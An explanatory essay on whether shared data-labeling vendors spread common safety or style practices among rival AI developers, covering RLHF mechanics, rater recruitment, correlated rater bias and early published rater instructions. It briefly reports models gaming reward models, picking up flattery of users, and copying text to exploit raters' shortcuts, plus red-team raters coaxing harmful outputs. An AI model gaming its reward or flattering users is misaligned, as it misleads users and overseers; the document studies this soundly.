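# Data-labeling vendors and the spread of safety training practice among AI developers

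## How human ratings train a chatbot, and who supplies them

Data-labeling vendors recruit and manage people to produce or judge training data for AI developers, the companies that train models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since the early 2020s, rival developers have bought this work from the same few vendors, mainly Scale AI, Surge AI and, later, Mercor. A developer's safety practice consists of the rules, data and procedures it uses to stop a model from causing harm, including rules for when the model should refuse. Did sharing vendors give the rivals a common safety practice, did it mostly spread conventions about what a good chatbot answer looks like, or did the vendors do little more than carry out each client's orders?

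A lot depends on who decides what a good answer is, and at what point in the process they decide it. Understanding this requires some knowledge of how the training works.

### What the vendors sell

After its first round of training, on a vast quantity of text, a language model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had only this first training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, federal funding rules and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Developers train models to answer questions like this partly with material that people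 have written or judged.

The vendors supplied three sorts of data for chatbots. One is the written example, in which a rater (a person paid to compare, score, write or attack model answers) receives a prompt and writes the answer an ideal assistant would give. The developer then trains the model to reproduce such answers word by word. Another is the preference comparison, a rater's record of which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. Lambert argues that comparisons work so well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Because a comparison is only relative, the model can learn from it even when both answers are wrong.

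Red-team data consist of prompts written to draw harmful answers from a model, the model's answers, and raters' judgments of those answers. Developers usually train models on these data in the same two ways. A rater's careful refusal of a dangerous request is a written example, and a rater's choice of the safer of two replies is a preference comparison. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, lists all three products among Surge AI's services; for red-teaming, Surge's raters tried to break a system's safety guidelines and then gave feedback on how to fix the failures.

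According to Lambert, model-written answers have since largely replaced human-written ones in training, except on some of the hardest problems. For comparisons, academic work finds that judgments made by a model, known as AI feedback, perform about as well as human ratings, yet the leading developers still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Vendors have meanwhile moved toward rubrics, which are long checklists of what a good answer to a particular task must contain, and toward simulated workspaces where a model practices tasks.

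### From one choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of a chatbot's answers to train its behavior. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on the forerunner of ChatGPT, describes what became the standard order: written examples, then comparisons, then reinforcement learning.

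Suppose a user asks whether bleach and vinegar together will clean a bathroom better than either alone. The developer has a model already trained on written examples produce two answers. Answer A warns in three sentences that the mixture gives off chlorine gas, and adds that anyone who has already mixed them should leave the room and let it air. Answer B gives the same warning, but under the fourth of six headings, after general advice about tiles. The rater picks A. On many rating screens, the rater also marks how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers have commonly reduced this to "A beat B" before training on it.

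Next the developer trains a reward model, a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for any answer to any prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired contests, connects the scores to the raters' choices. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

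The last expression is the logistic function of the score difference, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If the half-trained reward model scores A at 1.3 and B at 0.9, the difference is 0.4. Since e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1/1.67 is about 0.60, the model predicts a 60% chance that a rater will prefer A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.3 and 10.9 would give the same prediction. Ouyang and colleagues describe the difference as log odds. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.4, the score difference in this example.

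Training then compares the prediction with the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. Here it is about 0.51; if the rater had picked B, it would have been about 0.91. Each comparison adjusts the scores to reduce the penalty, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability. If the gap between A and B had already been 3, for a prediction of 95%, the rater's vote for A would have barely changed the scores. When raters disagree, their votes move the gap in opposite directions, and it settles where the prediction matches the split. If six in ten raters choose A, the gap settles at about 0.4.

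In the last step the chatbot itself changes. It writes a new answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody reads these answers as they go by. Because the score is only a stand-in for a rater's opinion, a model under enough pressure will find odd answers that score well and please no one, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a charge for straying. The quantity they maximized was, in essence,

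score − β · log(p/q)

where p is the probability that the chatbot now gives to the answer, q is the probability that the model trained on written examples gave to it, and β sets how strict the charge is.

The question about standardization is hard because the bleach comparison records only that A won, not why. The rater may have preferred A because the warning came first, which is a safety judgment, or because they disliked the other answer's six headings. The reward model learns whatever tends to go with winning across thousands of such choices, so the same piece of data can teach the chatbot both a rule about danger and a taste in formatting. Lambert describes several habits that models picked up this way, including longwindedness, heavy formatting and flattery of the user. Buyers often would not think to cover flattery in the criteria they give raters.

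### How a developer places an order

Most contracts in this trade are confidential, but Lambert describes one from the buyer's side. The account begins with the difficulty of getting a vendor to take the work at all. Good raters are scarce, vendors give priority to customers with large budgets or famous names, and work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, must be booked weeks ahead. A vendor may discount the first batches to win a customer. At this stage the vendor has considerable control, but only over timing and access.

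*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sorts the design choices in such a project into four groups: who rates, what instructions they get, how to check their work, and how to combine their judgments when they disagree. The instructions, called rater guidelines, are written rules on what to count as helpful, true, harmful or well written. According to Lambert, the buyer and the vendor agree on them together, and they grow into intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. So the client decides the substance, while the vendor has at least some influence on the wording. The extent of that influence is mostly invisible from outside and probably varies. OpenAI handled nearly everything itself in its early work. It set the screening test for raters, wrote the detailed instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room.

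The vendor more often recruits the raters. Surge's rating platform, DataAnnotation, requires applicants to pass tests that resemble the work, then monitors them with hidden quizzes, manual review and performance-tracking software. A vendor that screens and monitors raters this way has its own idea of what makes a good rater before it receives any client's brief.

A pilot comes next, though the contract may not call it that. Lambert writes that a typical order for comparisons runs for about six weeks, with a delivery every week. The first deliveries are for calibration. The developer reviews them, the two sides narrow the goals and the method, and the raters start again on revised terms. Buyers can expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model, but sometimes they aren't, often because the developer's training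 systems weren't ready. This timeline is for a small contract of around $500,000, and much larger ones can look quite different.

The rush has a technical cause. Developers want comparisons between answers from their own current model, or a closely related one, because each model has its own patterns and a reward model works best on the patterns it trained on. Comparisons that a vendor collected for one client are therefore poorly suited to another client several months later, while written examples don't become outdated in this way.

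Individual raters make the decisions during each batch, and the guidelines leave them more discretion than it may seem. Ouyang and colleagues' raters were screened and carefully instructed, but they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% that random choices would have produced.

Josh Dzieza's reporting on Mercor, which 凤凰网 carried in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a labeling project from the rater's side. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya joined several hundred people who made up questions that users might ask a chatbot, wrote ideal answers, and listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and contracts barred workers who guessed the name from telling even their colleagues. The project paused two days after Katya started, and some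 days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Under these conditions, a rater could easily work for two rival developers in the same month without knowing it.

The developer makes the final judgment of the data's quality. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese and American data trade, describes developers running ablations (training with and without a purchased batch and comparing the results) and blacklisting vendors whose data prove very poor. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on data that never reach a finished model.

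Coyne's paper offers useful terms for three roles that raters can play. They can serve as an *extension* of the designers, answering as the designers would if they had the time. They can supply *evidence*, as a physician does on whether medical advice is sound. Or they can have *authority*, as a representative sample of the public might, so that the designers owe some deference to their verdict. Coyne treats checks against the designers' own model answers as a clear sign of extension. Commercial labeling also looks mostly like extension, since the client writes the brief and has the right to discard the work, though the newer expert work is closer to evidence. That favors the view of vendors as order-takers, but it leaves open what happens in cases that no brief covers.

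### The main vendors

| Vendor | Founded | Workforce | Reported clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2016 | Gig workers on two platforms: Remotasks for images, Outlier for language models | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
| Surge AI | 2020 | More than 1 million gig workers in 50 countries, through its subsidiary DataAnnotation | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI |
| Mercor | 2023 | Professionals on short contracts, hired through AI interviews | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta |
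| Turing | 2018 | A pool of more than 3 million software developers | OpenAI |
| Appen | 1996 | A worldwide crowd of part-time contractors | Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google, Amazon |
| Sama | 2008 | Employees, many of them in Kenya and Uganda | OpenAI, Meta |
| GlobalLogic | 2000 | Staff and contractors of an engineering firm that Hitachi owns | Google |

Contrary Research supplies most of the detail on Scale, Surge and Turing. The fullest list of Mercor's clients is in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. That list adds two younger laboratories, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

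The companies took different routes into chatbot training. Scale, in which Meta has held a 49% stake since June 2025, made its name with self-driving cars, for which workers on Remotasks drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Edwin Chen started Surge after a decade of work on content moderation and recommendation systems at Twitter, Google and Facebook, where bad labels were a constant frustration. Mercor was a staffing agency. According to *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024, and Mercor's founders decided to sell to AI developers directly after hearing the engineers complain about missed pay. Turing also placed programmers with companies until OpenAI asked it for training data in 2022. Appen is older than the others and depended on five technology companies for 80% of its revenue. Workers have sued both Scale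 and Surge in California over pay.

Vendors' headcounts and client lists are not fully reliable. Mercor advertises more than 5 million experts in its network, but according to the English extract of Dzieza's report on beSpacific, about 30,000 work in a given week, well under 1% of that total. The industry's large headcounts consist mostly of people who once signed up. Lambert writes that some data companies have publicly named customers that never worked with them. Surge, by contrast, works under confidentiality agreements, and the DataAnnotation website does not mention Surge.

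However, the overlap between vendors' client lists is too large to be explained by loose marketing. Most of Surge's customers also have contracts with its rivals, according to Contrary Research, and Dzieza and Field report that all the AI developers use several suppliers. Each big vendor therefore serves many developers, which spread their orders across many vendors. A developer that dislikes one vendor's habits can take its next order elsewhere, which limits how far any single vendor could impose a house style.

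Mercor presents shared knowledge as a selling point. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, the chief executive's announcement of a new funding round, Foody (2026) states that AI laboratories and ordinary businesses draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that what Mercor learns from one group improves its work for the other. This is a pitch to investors and customers, and it describes an exchange between developers and businesses such as banks, which is a weaker claim than saying Mercor carries one developer's methods to a competitor. But the network keeps getting wider. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients.

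## How training practice could pass between rivals through a shared vendor

Mercor's selling point is that what it learns from one customer helps it serve another. Such lessons can pass between a vendor's rival clients in four ways. The same people may rate for several clients, vendor staff may reuse guideline templates and advice, the vendor's own hiring tests and quality checks may shape every client's raters, and the vendor may sell the same dataset twice. Developers try to block all four, but their measures are much better at stopping the transfer of documents than the transfer of habits.

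### Raters who work for several clients

Raters change projects often. Fowler (2026), in *I Work in Hollywood*, describes a screenwriter who worked 20 rating contracts on five platforms in eight months. The companies it names include Mercor, Outlier, Turing, Handshake and Micro1. A rater might judge whether a chatbot's tone was natural or annoying one week and, as part of a red team, coax models into giving recipes for household bombs another week. The same person can therefore carry both preferences about answers and a sense of what counts as dangerous from one project to the next.

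Katya, the writer in Dzieza's report on Mercor, had a new project within days after the first was canceled. Her job was now to judge how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable, in conversations that mostly seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English. The invitation gave her 45 minutes between signing the contract and an introductory video call, on a Sunday evening.

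Hiding the client's name from raters keeps them from telling one developer what another wants, but does much less to stop them from carrying habits between projects. Someone who has spent a month marking down answers that lack a safety warning may go on doing so, and has less reason to stop if they don't know that the client has changed. A developer can counter this with its own rater training and test questions, but only on points it has thought to test. Shared raters therefore seem more likely to pass on vague preferences than explicit rules, such as a list of chemicals that a model must not discuss.

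### Templates and advice from vendor staff

Vendors normally get their rules from the client. *SAM 3* (2025), the paper on a Meta model that picks out objects in images, describes the routine in unusual detail. The research team met the vendor every week, answered its questions about hard cases in a spreadsheet, and updated the guidelines as new cases came up. The vendor's quality team then checked the raters' work against the researchers' answers. The raters were labeling images, not rating chatbot responses, but it is hard to find a clearer case of a vendor carrying out a client's rules.

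A vendor's staff learn which cases cause trouble and how one client settled them. They could raise the same questions with the next client, or suggest the same answers, without copying anyone's guidelines. Developers sometimes add to this knowledge on purpose. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given some suppliers of RL environments (simulated workspaces with tasks and an automatic grader) tips on building them, and that it probably requires most suppliers to use particular software frameworks. A supplier could later apply that knowledge to a rival's order.

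Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that years of such exchanges have concentrated know-how in a few vendors, and cites an industry count that gives four American companies more than 75% of the market. Dagher also argues for restricting sales to China, and so has a reason to stress how much the vendors know. The know-how in question is about making good data, which need not include any view on when a model should refuse. The evidence that vendors act as advisers is weaker still. The best of it comes from the investment firm Wing, which predicts in *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market* that leading developers will prefer suppliers who act as embedded "thought partners". This is an investor's forecast about environments, and it doesn't document any advice that anyone took.

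Several things make it harder for training practice to spread this way. *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, a newsletter post by seanzcai, describes how some buyers keep their own environments and ask vendors only for data that fit the buyer's specification. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI, found that developers were also moving work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Vendors often can't see what happens to their product after delivery, so they may not know which of their methods worked. But they do see what the client orders next, and if a developer orders 5,000 more examples of polite refusals, the vendor can infer that the earlier ones were probably useful.

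A vendor also has strong commercial reasons to keep its clients' secrets. Mercor took about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from developers of AI models, according to 茄子. A reputation for passing on secrets could badly damage that business. Kourabi and Patel report that when Meta bought its stake in Scale AI, several developers mostly stopped using Scale so that Meta wouldn't see which data they wanted most. The developers evidently thought a vendor's records could reveal a lot.

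### Hiring tests and quality checks

*PLLuM* (2025), the paper on a family of Polish language models, describes an entry test that the project ran itself, and a vendor's test might work the same way. Candidates did sample tasks and received feedback on their errors. They could start real work only if their judgments agreed closely enough with expert labels, so whoever writes those labels also determines who does the work.

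Suppose 1,000 people apply to a vendor, and half prefer short answers while half prefer long ones. The expert labels happen to favor short answers, so 80% of the first group pass and 40% of the second. The vendor now has 400 people who prefer short answers and 200 who prefer long ones. Every client that draws on this pool without further screening gets twice as many labelers who prefer short answers as long ones, though no client requested this.

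Checks during the work can strengthen the effect. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, an investor research report, describes Surge tracking raters' accuracy on questions with known answers, their agreement with one another, and a trust score for each worker. If the score follows a rater from project to project, one client's idea of good work can influence which raters are offered work for the next. Measuring agreement is a particular problem because raters who share a bias agree with one another, so the check will pass them and flag the raters who lack the bias.

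To remedy this, clients can select the workers themselves, as OpenAI did early on, and Sacra notes that Surge's customers can specify narrow worker profiles. But developers still hand over much of the management. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, quotes Anthropic's account of Claude 3, in which several outside platforms engage and manage the workers who compare answers and probe for safety weaknesses. For the open dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Scale AI and another vendor, Translated, contracted and managed the raters. Scale also ran discussion channels with specially trained moderators. If raters ask these moderators how to treat a borderline answer, the vendor's staff are interpreting the client's rules as well as enforcing them.

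### The same data sold twice

Selling the same dataset to two developers would be the most direct route, and the easiest to block by contract. Preference comparisons go out of date quickly, so reselling them makes little sense, but written examples, red-team prompts and RL environments keep their value for longer.

Barber and Denain found that environments are sold both exclusively and non-exclusively, with exclusive deals costing several times as much. Kourabi and Patel put more weight on exclusivity, reporting that most of the young companies they name work under exclusive contracts, often for no more than three customers. Both accounts can be right if small specialists and large vendors sell differently, but neither gives the share of sales that are exclusive. An environment sold to two developers would pass on more than a batch of ratings would, because it comes with an automatic grader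 that contains a definition of success. In most of the environments these writers describe, however, success means working code or a correct spreadsheet, so two developers could share hundreds of them and still disagree entirely about what a model should refuse.

### What sharing a component does

The general idea behind all these routes has a name, the component-sharing hypothesis. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed that when several decision-makers use systems built from the same parts, such as training data or an underlying model, the systems will tend to fail the same people. They measured this with a ratio:

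homogenization = (share of people whom every system fails) / (share expected if the systems failed independently)

If two lenders' systems each misjudge 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, we would expect both to misjudge the same applicant 1% of the time. If this happens 4% of the time, the ratio of observed to expected shared errors is 4.

To test the effect of shared data, the researchers trained small prediction models on German credit records, American census records and a third dataset. They trained the models for different tasks either on the same people's records or on separate samples of the same population. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, though in some runs it made no difference or lowered it. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so checking each model's accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect.

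The gap between the conditions closed as the samples grew, because models trained on two large samples from one population learn nearly the same things. By analogy, a vendor might make two clients' models alike without selling both the same ratings, if each client bought a large batch from the same pool of raters. But Bommasani and colleagues did not test models trained on different populations, which is the comparison needed between developers who share a vendor and developers who use different ones.

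Sharing a model gave mixed results. In predicting whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings or necklaces, systems trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs failed more uniformly than systems built on CLIP, a general image model, although the researchers had expected the CLIP systems to fail most uniformly. On text, the method that changed the shared model least produced the most uniform failures, but two methods that changed very different amounts of it produced about equally uniform failures. The researchers guess that CLIP's much broader training kept the photograph systems built on it from picking up the quirks of one narrow dataset. If so, a shared component matters most when there is little else to dilute its influence. A chatbot learns from a vast quantity of other text before it is trained on any vendor's ratings, and this could weaken the effect of the ratings' quirks,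 though rating data come late in training and act directly on how the model answers.

Bommasani and colleagues worried mainly about people shut out everywhere at once. An earlier paper, Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), suggests that uniformity can also hurt the firms. It models two employers that can each rank candidates privately or use one vendor's more accurate ranking. If both use the vendor, whichever hires second has to take the next name on the same list and loses the benefit of an independent ranking. Under fairly general conditions, both employers rationally choose the vendor, and both make worse hires on average than if neither had.

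Raghavan has since co-written a reply to the view that uniformity is bad in itself, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). He and Hedden point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. They give more weight to the concern that uniformity loses information. In their simulations, employers with independent information did better than employers who all relied on one source of the same quality. But when the shared source pooled everything the independent employers had known, the employers using it were as good at identifying the best candidates and made better hires along the way. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical.

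For chatbots, this means a common safety practice that drew on several developers' experience might be better than any of their separate practices. One that only reproduced a vendor's hiring test would not have that advantage. The argument about exclusion transfers less well, because chatbot answers, unlike jobs, are not limited in number. One chatbot's refusal doesn't free another to reply, and if all of them refuse the same harmless medical question, the person asking gets no answer. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar exception for film awards, which could all go to one actor.

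### Why more ratings do not remove a shared bias

A developer can buy more data from a vendor to average out the mistakes that raters make independently, but this won't remove the mistakes they have in common, however much it buys.

Let each label contain an error with variance σ² (the average squared size of the error), and let r be the correlation between any two raters' errors. One can then split the error into a part common to all the raters, with variance rσ², and a part peculiar to each, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging n labels shrinks only the peculiar part:

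variance of the average = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

The average of m fully independent labels would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent labels that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 10,000 labels and a correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of raters, m is about 99. A million labels would raise m only to about 100, because it can never exceed 1/r. To do better, the developer needs raters whose errors have a different source, which is one reason to use several vendors.

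*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same formula to 1,000 raters in groups of 200. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 figure is illustrative, and the paper notes that nobody has directly measured this correlation among chatbot raters.

Their paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no findings about any real model. The hypothesis is that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If strain affects 20% of the ratings and makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, overall support for that answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Correlation between the raters' errors doesn't change the size of this shift, but it makes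 the shift harder to measure because there are fewer independent opinions.

Training can enlarge a three-point difference. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a move from 50% to 53% widens the gap in reward scores by about 0.12. At the theoretical optimum of the last training stage, this multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

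Raters at a shared vendor may rotate between distressing safety work and ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers, under the same management. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say public evidence doesn't establish that this happens. Most of what outsiders know about strain on workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparison work.

### How a client's instructions change the channel

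So far the shared bias has been a fixed quantity. How alike it makes two developers depends on what else influences their ratings.

Here is an invented example. Two developers buy comparisons from one vendor. For each of many features of an answer, such as headings, apologies or a closing warning, the raters give somewhat more or less credit than ordinary users would. Call the difference the rating error. One part of it comes from the vendor's pool and is the same for both developers, with a standard deviation (its typical size across features) of 0.3. The other part comes from each developer's own instructions, has a standard deviation of 0.6, and is unrelated between the two. The correlation between the developers' errors is the common variance divided by the total:

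0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.2

If both developers send thin instructions, so that the part specific to each falls to 0.1, the correlation rises to 0.09/0.10, or 0.9. The developers' errors become nearly identical even though the vendor's part hasn't changed.

Ratings can be good even when the two developers' errors are highly correlated. In this example, the typical total error fell from about 0.67 to about 0.32, so both developers moved closer to what users want, though more of their remaining error was shared. Detailed rules may also reduce the vendor's part of the error, because they leave raters fewer gaps to fill from habit. If that part fell to 0.1 while the developer-specific part stayed at 0.6, the correlation would drop to about 0.03.

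This channel is therefore weaker when clients give the vendor detailed rules. That gives some reason to expect more convergence in style than in safety, because a developer is likely to have a written policy on weapons or self-harm but much less likely to have one on how many headings are too many. But safety instructions are also thin on some questions, such as how apologetic a refusal should sound or what to do with a request that is only slightly suspicious. A vendor's habits could settle those questions for several developers, even if each had written its own list of forbidden subjects.

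### What each answer predicts

The three possible answers to the question of standardization make different predictions:

| Where to look | Common safety practice | Common product-quality conventions | Vendors as executors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines for different clients | The same refusal rules, with wording that began at the vendor | Different refusal rules, with similar or missing advice on style | Each client's own rules on both |
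| The same raters under two clients' rules | Safety judgments barely change | Safety judgments follow the client, but tastes in style persist | Both follow the client |
| A developer that changes vendors | Refusals shift | Length, tone or formatting shifts | Little changes unless the rules do |
| Developers with no vendor in common | They differ more in what they refuse | They differ more in style | They differ no more than developers that share one |

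Similarity between finished models, even if measured precisely, can't show on its own whether a practice passed through a shared vendor. Developers read one another's papers, train on much of the same web text, hire one another's staff and sometimes train on the answers of a rival's model. Any of these could lead two chatbots to refuse the same requests or use bullet points in the same way. Matching guidelines are also ambiguous, unless the wording appeared at the vendor before it appeared at either client. The answer may also differ across a vendor's work, because a developer may rely on the vendor's judgment for style but write all of its safety rules itself.

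A developer could tell the explanations apart fairly cheaply. It would send the same 1,000 pairs of answers to two vendors under one set of guidelines, and then to one of those vendors under a second set. It would also need to repeat a batch unchanged, since even carefully screened raters often disagree. If 27% of the choices flipped in the unchanged repeat, 29% with a new vendor and 45% with new guidelines, the vendor would be adding almost nothing of its own. If most of the extra flips came with the new vendor instead, the developer could check which pairs had flipped. Flips on pairs that differed in tone or layout would point to product-quality conventions, while flips on borderline refusals would point to a common safety practice. Outsiders can't place such orders with the developers' own guidelines, so they have to work from published papers, leaked instructions and the dates on which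 developers changed suppliers.

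## What developers' published papers say about their raters and instructions

Between 2019 and 2023, several research teams published detailed accounts of who rated their models' answers and what they told those raters to look for. These papers are still useful because they date from the years when a common standard would have begun to form, and developers have published little as detailed since. Most of the projects involved a few dozen people, and Scale and Surge have since become far bigger businesses.

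### Who rated the early models

OpenAI was already buying ratings from Scale AI in 2019. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), Scale's raters chose the best of four continuations of a passage, or the best of four summaries of a text. For each task, the researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves.

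After training on 60,000 ratings, the summarization model mostly copied whole sentences from the original, and Scale's raters preferred its summaries to ones people had written. OpenAI had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't told them to penalize copying. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying was an easy way to be accurate, and that some raters may have checked for it as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, the model learned the raters' shortcut, which OpenAI's instructions hadn't ruled out. The researchers also warned against using Scale's raters to evaluate a model trained on their ratings, since the model could have learned the quirks of the labeling process.

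OpenAI collected data for WebGPT, a model that searched the web and cited its sources, first from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and then from Surge AI. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that 46 contractors from Surge supplied about 75% of the data and ten from Upwork about 25%. Five people produced roughly half of the data. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, followed a few months later and used about 40 raters from Upwork and Scale.

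Anthropic recruited American workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, and added others from Upwork for its first large set of preference comparisons (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It used neither Scale nor Surge for this set. The researchers chose about 30 regular raters, mainly by reading their conversations with the model and judging how varied and sophisticated those conversations were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

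Later in 2022, Anthropic hired ten participants through Surge for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which studied whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable chatbot. Outside the commercial laboratories, the Chinese vendor AIJet Data provided the raters for a Peking University safety dataset described in *BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

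| Published | Developer and project | Source of raters | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, style and summaries | Scale AI | Scale's workforce | Choose the best of four texts | Researchers with raters: 38% on positive sentiment, 46% on summaries |
| December 2021 | OpenAI, WebGPT | Surge AI and Upwork | 46 and 10 | Research and write answers; compare two answers | Researchers with raters: 74%; among raters: 73% |
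| March 2022 | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Upwork and Scale AI | About 40 | Write answers; rank four to nine answers | Among raters: 73% |
| April 2022 | Anthropic, helpful and harmless data | MTurk and Upwork | About 30 regulars and a larger occasional group | Choose between two answers during a conversation | Researchers with raters: about 63% |
| November 2022 | Anthropic, scalable oversight | Surge AI | 10 | Answer test questions with a chatbot's help | None, as the questions had known answers |
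| 2023 | Peking University, BeaverTails | AIJet Data | 70 | Mark answers safe or unsafe; rank them | Researchers with vendor: 60–70%, later 88–92% |

The 2019 percentages look worse than they are, because two people choosing at random among four texts would agree only 25% of the time. A rough correction is

adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, 0 means random choices and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between OpenAI's 2019 researchers and Scale's raters was 0.17 on sentiment and 0.28 on summaries. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, which is 0.47 on the scale. Agreement between researchers and raters was 0.48 for WebGPT and 0.26 at Anthropic. The tasks were different and the teams didn't all treat ties alike, so small gaps mean little. Still, OpenAI's researchers agreed with their WebGPT raters about as well as the 2019 researchers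 had agreed among themselves. OpenAI had given the WebGPT raters a detailed instruction document, a paid trial and about 100 test comparisons that the researchers had also completed, while Anthropic's raters had much more room to follow their own taste.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the people who trained it. They hired a second group of raters from the same vendors, without the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, and agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77%. In another test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by raters whose data they had been trained on, and 70% of those made by other raters. Individual raters' quirks therefore seem to have made little difference. But everyone in these tests came through Upwork or Scale,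 so the tests couldn't detect a preference shared by the whole pool.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told their raters

OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT focused on sensitive material, meaning text likely to provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. Candidates flagged such material, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written replies. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because they could not legally hire contractors by demographic group.

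The instructions for the final evaluation defined three qualities:

- A helpful answer follows the user's intention, in clear language and without rambling.
- A truthful answer doesn't invent details or mislead. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should correct the premise.
- A harmless answer avoids physical, psychological or social harm to people, as well as damage to property, institutions or the environment.

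In borderline cases, raters were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

OpenAI had InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness first when making training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, "this is what we really care about". Raters could still favor a much more helpful answer in that evaluation if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. The researchers had put off teaching the model to refuse because it involved difficult design decisions, and InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when it could cause harm. They had also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", since this required too much speculation about how someone would use it, and instead asked narrower questions, such as whether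 the text contained violence or denigrated a protected group.

Anthropic left more to its raters. Bai and colleagues write that they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, hoping that varied opinions would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Anthropic did warn workers about invented web links and statistics, and told them not to reward the assistant for false claims about itself, such as having a son who was good with animals. The assistant was supposed to politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. In a separate red-team task, workers tried to make the model behave badly and then chose the *more* harmful of its two answers.

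If a user asked for help planning a bank robbery and the model produced two responses, a detailed plan and a polite refusal, OpenAI's priorities would lead a rater making training data to pick the plan and a rater in the final evaluation to pick the refusal. An Anthropic rater on the red-team task would also pick the plan, but as the worse answer, and Anthropic would then train its model to avoid it. The same choice therefore had opposite meanings in the two companies' training data. No common safety standard existed at this point, at least on the basic question of whether to help with a crime.

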